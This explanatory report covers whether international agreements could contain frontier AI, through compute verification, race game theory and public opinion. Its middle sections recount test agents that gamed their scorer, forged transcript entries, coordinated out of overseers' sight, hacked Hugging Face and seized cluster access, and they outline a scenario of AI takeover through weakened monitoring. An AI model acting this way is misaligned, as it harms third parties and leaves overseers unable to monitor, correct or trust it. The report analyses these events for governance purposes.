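# Can international agreements contain frontier AI development, and who would have to take part?

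## What would it mean to contain frontier AI by international agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. It includes the models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, and stronger, unreleased models that their developers use internally. Containing frontier AI by international agreement would mean that states promise one another to limit this work. The limit could be a ban, a cap on the size of training projects, a slower pace, or conditions that developers must meet before continuing.

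The case for containing frontier AI by international agreement, rather than country by country, rests on dangers that cross borders. Two often cited are AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, cites arms control as evidence that risks this large can lead even rivals to cooperate. Unlike a warhead, though, frontier AI changes every few months, so a limit that seems strict when diplomats write it may be outdated by the time parliaments ratify it.

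### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier AI developers buy or rent specialised chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, and connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centers with fast links, so that they can work together on a single calculation. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

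The model is a huge collection of numbers, known as parameters or weights. In pretraining, the chips process an enormous body of text and computer code. The model predicts the next fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of repetitions, the model has absorbed a great deal but is still a poor assistant. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer and correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass tests. In this report, training means both stages. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to run thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks step by step, using software tools) all day.

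Compute is the amount of calculation all of this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pretraining at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each guess and about four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, needs around 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Pretraining this model would take about 7,000 years on one H100, or 26 days on 100,000 of them.

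That arithmetic is the main reason people think containment might be possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that frontier training needs compute in quantities that have doubled about every six months for a decade, that the hardware is bulky enough to notice, that outsiders can measure it, and that few companies have enough of it. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them.

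The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Its *Summary* of its own research on verification calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute cap allows more capable models over time. Most chips that run models can also train them, so counting chips does not reveal how their owner is using them.

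Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, further complicate containment. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published such models. An agreement could govern whether a company trains and publishes one, but it could do very little about what people do with the copies afterwards, because nobody can recall them.

### What states could promise each other

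The possible agreements run from modest to drastic.

| Agreement | What the parties promise | What a suspicious rival would want to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | To tell each other about large training projects and the models that come out of them | Whether the declarations are complete |
| Reporting incidents | To notify each other when a model causes serious harm or nearly does | Whether anyone is keeping an incident quiet |
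| Common safety tests | To put models through the same tests for dangerous abilities | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Pacing | To slow the growth of capabilities deliberately, without stopping it | How fast the other side's best models improve, including unreleased ones |
| Caps on training | To keep every training run below an agreed amount of compute | Where the chips are and what they are computing |
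| Ban on superintelligence | Not to build AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks | Whether any project, open or secret, is heading there |

The promises are ordered by how much they would restrict a developer, which is different from how hard they are to verify. Incident reporting is one of the less restrictive promises, but it is hard to check because an unreported incident leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. A cap on training is far more restrictive but easier to check, because inspectors can visit the buildings that house the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar distinction. It finds that developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, but that parties could verify the amount of compute and its split between training and inference, either now or soon. A ban on superintelligence would be the hardest to verify, because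 no test can show before training what a model will be able to do. In practice, such a ban would probably have to rely on a training cap as well.

Modest agreements can also grow into stronger ones. In one scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. Formally, this is information sharing, but whoever confirms the notices could also refuse them, and the Board notes that the scheme could become a licensing system.

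Support for the stronger end also comes from within the industry. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Pachocki's proposal is a form of pacing, while MIRI goes much further, holding that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

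### Checking, agreeing and wanting

People who argue about containment often conflate three questions: whether anyone could check that the parties comply, whether states would agree to it, and whether it would be a good thing. Answering one doesn't settle the others, so "it can't be verified", "China would never sign" and "it would throw away the benefits" are separate objections.

Checking compliance, usually called verification, is the technical part of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as any tool or process that gives one side "greater confidence" in the other's compliance, usually because it would catch a breach. Such mechanisms don't provide certainty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explicitly distinguishes verification from enforcement. An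 inspector may find an illegal training run, but someone else has to decide how to respond.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough optimistic case that verification could work. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. For rules on AI in data centers, it estimates that a few years of serious effort might be enough. It is much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The effort would include building and installing new monitoring equipment, and experts disagree about how feasible that is. For monitoring features in the chips themselves, the UN Scientific Advisory Board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

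Whether states would agree depends partly on how well compliance can be verified. A government that wants a deal may still refuse it if it doubts that its rival will comply. Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes like this: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races while the rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the rival secretly races. It prefers mutual restraint even to racing while its rival holds back. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will comply. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds, so a government that is 60% sure its rival will comply would refuse the deal.

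Verification raises p and also softens the worst case, because a government that catches cheating early can restart its own work before it falls far behind. If the worst case scores 1 instead of 0, the confidence the government needs drops from two-thirds to one-half. The scores are made up, but their structure reflects a worry raised in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. Better inspection does not make a government want a treaty if it would rather win the race than see both sides stop. At most, the fear of getting caught might make it keep one.

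Verification also has drawbacks. A government may regard inspectors as spies, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts like the location of chips could reveal strategic secrets. A country that is well ahead might also see no need to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart concede that cooperation may be unnecessary if, for instance, the United States can preserve its lead with strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around its models.

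People also disagree about whether containment is desirable at all. Slowing frontier AI would slow progress in medicine and science, and whoever runs the limits would gain power over everyone else's technology. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), argues that automated research could help make AI safe and build defenses against dangerous systems, which would count against stopping it. It also says that this does not make rapid self-improvement an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on democratic choice. Inspection technology will not settle this disagreement, which is about how likely the dangers are and who should get to decide.

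### Where AI stands in December 2026

American companies lead in frontier AI. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software, the order flips, with Claude at 167 and Astra at 164. Both companies have since released successors. Which model is ahead depends on the test, and this complicates writing a capability limit into a treaty.

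The best-known measure of speed is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a capable newcomer to the project two hours, though the model itself usually works several times faster than that.

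GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the original chart the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that trend held, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold during two years of treaty negotiations.

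The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same tenfold increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at longer task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

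The larger doubt concerns work that computers can't grade. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds to this doubt with data from inside the companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI sees in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's. His comparison contains little or nothing from Anthropic, which has published less. Still, a gap that size is hard to dismiss, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

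This matters for containment because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. If this has already begun, states have less time to act than they would if progress were steady. OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Its November figures were more mixed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

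In the closest outside look, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 once it included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no bottleneck and says that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR's range is too wide to support that forecast, though even its low end is an acceleration. The evidence that METR's staff found most persuasive is not public.

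Anthropic redacted most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's stated reason, which was that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but any government would give a foreign inspector the same reason, and Anthropic gave it to an inspector it had let in voluntarily.

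## Why does it matter to societies who controls the course of AI?

In most industries, companies decide what to build, and governments step in once a product hurts someone. People who want society to have more say over frontier AI give four reasons. Humans could lose control of the systems. Criminals or hostile states could use them against people in other countries. Whoever controls the best models could become too powerful. And the people making the big decisions now are mostly unelected company executives. The main evidence on loss of control is an incident in July 2026, which is also relevant to the other three reasons.

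### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

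According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in a shared software store in May, though OpenAI meant to keep most of its agents apart. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on July 7.

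By the next day the agents had a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they did with it. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use did not lead to a solution. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden string without doing the exercise, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

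The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents eventually took part. A few declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They gained nothing from it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

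OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. By July 19, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

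Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

### Rogue machines or bad engineering?

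The two main accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The second motive is more worrying because it is aimed at the means of oversight. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed contained false entries, where the command shown was not the one the computer had run. All the false entries they found were small trials. Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer rather than a person, but false entries could also mislead a human reviewer, who would read the same transcripts.

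Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the story of machines going rogue is entirely wrong. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for skipping basic engineering and says talk of autonomy excuses OpenAI while making its products look unstoppable. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that the same language will weaken the inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. OpenAI's own findings give the critics considerable support. The company says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency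 to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is far more alarmed. In Cotra's personal view, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra argues that after another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. They could then draw newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed them more of its work, they could come to control the development of later models, at a time when governments and armies might depend on them.

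Each step is a guess, and the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people. The step with the best evidence is the one that sounds least plausible, that the company wouldn't notice. OpenAI's staff saw a message board in June and let the run continue, and the company then missed an attack on another firm until a week after it happened. But OpenAI regained control once it understood what was going on. The July lapse lasted days or weeks and did limited damage, and people could still switch the systems off.

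How long that stays true depends on how quickly the models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, but he doesn't treat the incident as one company's failure, and says similar, milder incidents have happened at Anthropic too. Khlaaf's diagnosis doesn't make the forecast less worrying, because if one of the richest developers in the world neglected the basics, others probably will too. But the diagnosis does change the remedy, since engineering standards and legal liability might prevent a repeat without any limit on training.

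### Harm that crosses borders

A model built in one country can do damage in any other, where people can't vote for the government that regulates its developer. Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use agents like these once comparable models are widely available.

July's attack was unintended, but it gives an idea of what a victim would see. When Hugging Face published its first account, it did not know whose model had attacked it, and it wrongly suggested either a commercial model with broken safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI, which like Hugging Face has its headquarters in the United States, admitted responsibility a day after making the connection. Had the target been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent a week studying a large, skilled attack with signs of an American origin and no explanation.

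That is a strong reason for governments to warn each other about incidents quickly, but a weaker reason to limit development, because defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. An agreement that stopped developers from publishing such models would deny them to attackers, but also to companies in Hugging Face's position.

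### Who would hold the power?

Rulers and company bosses have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken that check. A government could watch and police its citizens with few willing helpers, and a company far ahead of its rivals could gain more economic power than most states. Autonomous weapons are the clearest case, since an army of them has no soldiers to disobey. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, recalls Amodei's argument in February that democracies might one day have to field such weapons in self-defence if their enemies did so first. Two governments that both fear tyranny could therefore each build weapons that make tyranny easier.

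So far this is mostly a forecast. Several companies are competing at the frontier, and the official inquiries into OpenAI show that it is still subject to the state. But the companies already control information. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. They could not query the model mainly responsible. They praise OpenAI's openness and say that their report flags any important redactions. But they also admit that they made some judgement calls during drafting partly out of fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason for that fear, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

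### Decisions that nobody voted on

On June 27, a few on-call employees decided whether OpenAI's agents should continue. Much bigger decisions lie ahead, including how much decision-making, if any, people should hand over to AI. AI leaders argued publicly about that in November.

Mills reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited a past remark by Amodei that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Supporters of this view argue, for example, that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers would cause avoidable deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the idea of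 a gradual handover terrible.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its article. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

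Amodei's distinction works well for driving a car but badly for much of what governments do. Choosing which patient gets a kidney, who qualifies for a benefit, or which suspect to investigate is a task. A society could hand over thousands of such tasks to AI, each for a good reason, without voting to let AI govern it. For now, executives who mostly agree about human control are deciding where to draw the line.

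Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, conducted September 24–28 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall figure at 63% in February, with another 16% unsure, and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put it at 71% in early May. The Hugging Face attack happened between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls, and there is no sign that it changed opinion much,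 though the pollsters worded their questions differently.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty. In a Fox News poll that posed something closer to the real trade-off, 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). President Trump opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll rated competition with China as highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). However, 39% of voters trust neither party to handle AI well. All these respondents are also American, so their answers don't show what people think in China, whose government would have to sign any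 serious agreement, or in the many other countries that would live with the result.

### What containment could cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so postponing a cure by one year would mean about that many more deaths. With some 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 800. People who put that chance at several percent find the delay easy to justify. Opponents can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that delay would reduce the danger, especially if a less careful developer used the time to take the lead. The number of lives lost also depends on the kind of agreement. A cap on new training runs would leave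 hospitals and laboratories free to use existing models, and Amodei proposes slowing progress rather than stopping it. Economic growth involves a similar trade-off, and poor countries have the most to lose from waiting.

Another objection is that containment would require worldwide monitoring of computing, a problem that gets worse with time. The one-trillion-parameter model described earlier would take 26 days to pretrain on 100,000 H100 chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, then after five years 1,000 chips could do the same job in 11 days. Inspectors who started with a few giant data centers would then have to watch universities and medium-sized companies too. Supporters reply that counting specialised chips in large buildings is very different from reading people's messages, and that an agreement could expire before monitoring spread that far. That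 answer works for a pause of a few years but not for a permanent ban.

An international body that decided which training runs could go ahead would have a power that no company has today. It could favour its strongest members or leak one country's secrets to another, and if it ran its own laboratory, it could keep the best models for itself. The obvious safeguard is to divide the work, so that inspectors only measure and report, governments decide how to respond, and nobody at the agency builds AI. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow enforcement. And it would do little for people outside the most powerful member states, because control would pass from company executives to officials they hadn't elected either.

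Finally, limits could lock in the advantage of whoever is ahead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Chinese or Indian government could reasonably refuse limits that preserve that lead. But whether limits do this depends on how they are designed. Reserving licences for existing developers would protect the leaders, as would a freeze during which the United States kept restricting chip sales. An equal cap on everyone's training runs would let the leaders keep their existing models but allow others to catch up to the cap, so it would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

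## Why do companies and countries not simply slow down on their own?

The people who run frontier AI companies could slow down without a treaty, and some of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, say the industry should. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI responded that AI development may one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The usual explanation for why developers want everyone to slow down but don't slow down much themselves is that they are in a race.

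### Temptation and trust

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally strong, and each must decide whether to pace or to race without knowing what the other will do. The made-up scores below rate each outcome for each developer, counting everything that developer cares about.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

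If A expects B to pace, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A could end up here without being greedy, since it might believe that it is the more careful developer and want to win for everyone's sake.

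The score for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2 if AI built in a hurry endangers its own builder, or if courts and customers punish recklessness. The table shows only A's scores because B's mirror them.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 |

A now does best by copying B. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should pace if q is above one-half. The government described earlier, which had to be two-thirds sure of its rival, faced the same kind of choice. Neither developer wants to race if the other paces, but two developers that distrust each other will still race. This game is called the Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer together but only a hare alone.

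People who argue about pausing AI often talk past each other because some are discussing a pause by one country and others a joint pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. That objection applies to a pause by the United States alone. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse a deal, or sign one and secretly break it.

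### What it takes to deter cheating

In the version where racing alone is worth 4, suppose A and B agree to pace. Here p is the probability that inspectors catch a cheat, not that the rival complies. If they catch one, the deal collapses and both sides race, which is worth 1 to each. If B keeps the deal, A can expect 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, from cheating and 3 from keeping the deal. Keeping it is better for A when p is above one-third, so inspectors could miss six violations out of ten and cheating would still be the worse choice.

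Inspection turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but it does not remove the need for trust, because A still does better by cheating if it is sure that B will cheat. With p at two-thirds, A gets exactly 2 by cheating on an honest partner, as in the second table. As in the earlier example, inspection also raises A's payoff when it keeps the deal and B cheats, here from 0 to an average of two-thirds, so A should keep the deal if it is more than 25% sure that B will.

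The one-third threshold depends heavily on the scores. If undetected cheating paid 10, because the winner would dominate everyone else, p would have to be above 78%. A deal is therefore hardest to protect when governments think AI will decide who runs the world. If the cheat kept a head start after getting caught and scored 2 instead of 1, p would have to be above 50%. False alarms would also raise the threshold, from one-third to 40% if inspectors wrongly accused an honest party one time in ten and every accusation ended the deal.

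The model also leaves out timing, so catching a cheat after two years counts as much as catching one after two weeks. It assumes the injured side will respond, though a government might prefer to ignore an awkward finding. There are more than two real developers, and each can slow down a little or a lot, not just fully or not at all. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a cheat risks losing future deals. The table has no score for the public, which bears much of the danger.

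### Racing to the precipice

Developers usually have to decide how many precautions to skip, more than whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

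Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The scale runs from e = 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to e = 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing to build AI, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let s be each team's safety level, e its enmity towards the others, and μ the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, each team settles at a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster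 is 25%.

The surprising result is what happens when the teams learn more. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

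In a model of an AI race, a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety because that is its only way to win. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is a full point ahead can be completely safe.

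To stop cheating, the parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying, but knowing exactly how far ahead those rivals are could make the parties more reckless. Inspectors could report only on compliance, but that would help less than it once might have, because developers already reveal their relative positions by publishing benchmark scores, which put OpenAI and Anthropic almost level. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model doesn't include a treaty, so the teams in it can't use what they learn to hold each other to a promise.

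The percentages are not forecasts. No real project has a 0% risk, and real teams don't know their chance of causing a disaster. A team that underestimates the risk will cut more corners than the model predicts. The race in the model also ends at a finish line, whereas companies might go on overtaking each other for years.

### When rivals cooperate anyway

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* what would help competing developers cooperate on safety. They started with the same comparison of averages as in the tables above, using letters instead of numbers. Cooperation gets easier when developers trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by showing restraint alone, and gain less by exploiting a cautious rival. It also gets easier when a race between everyone looks worse, which is why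 a frightening accident can help a negotiation.

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from being first, yet they don't usually compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. That lowers the reward for cutting safety when rivals don't. AI companies face weaker pressure, because customers can't judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

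Companies can create some of this pressure themselves. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, opening up to oversight, and rewarding developers that follow common standards. They also compare two American attempts at self-regulation, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can punish offenders. If that is right, AI companies would have trouble policing themselves without government enforcement.

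Very fast AI progress could undo much of this. Rivals are more likely to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again, but such fast progress would make the race more like a single round. Recursive self-improvement would therefore weaken the incentive to keep a promise at about the time the promise mattered most.

### Anthropic's six weeks

No developer in the first table ever slows down alone, but Anthropic did something close to that in November 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American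 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how AI speeds up AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) confirms that the delay covers only pretraining. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use when the run starts, so the delayed AI model makes up most of the lost time.

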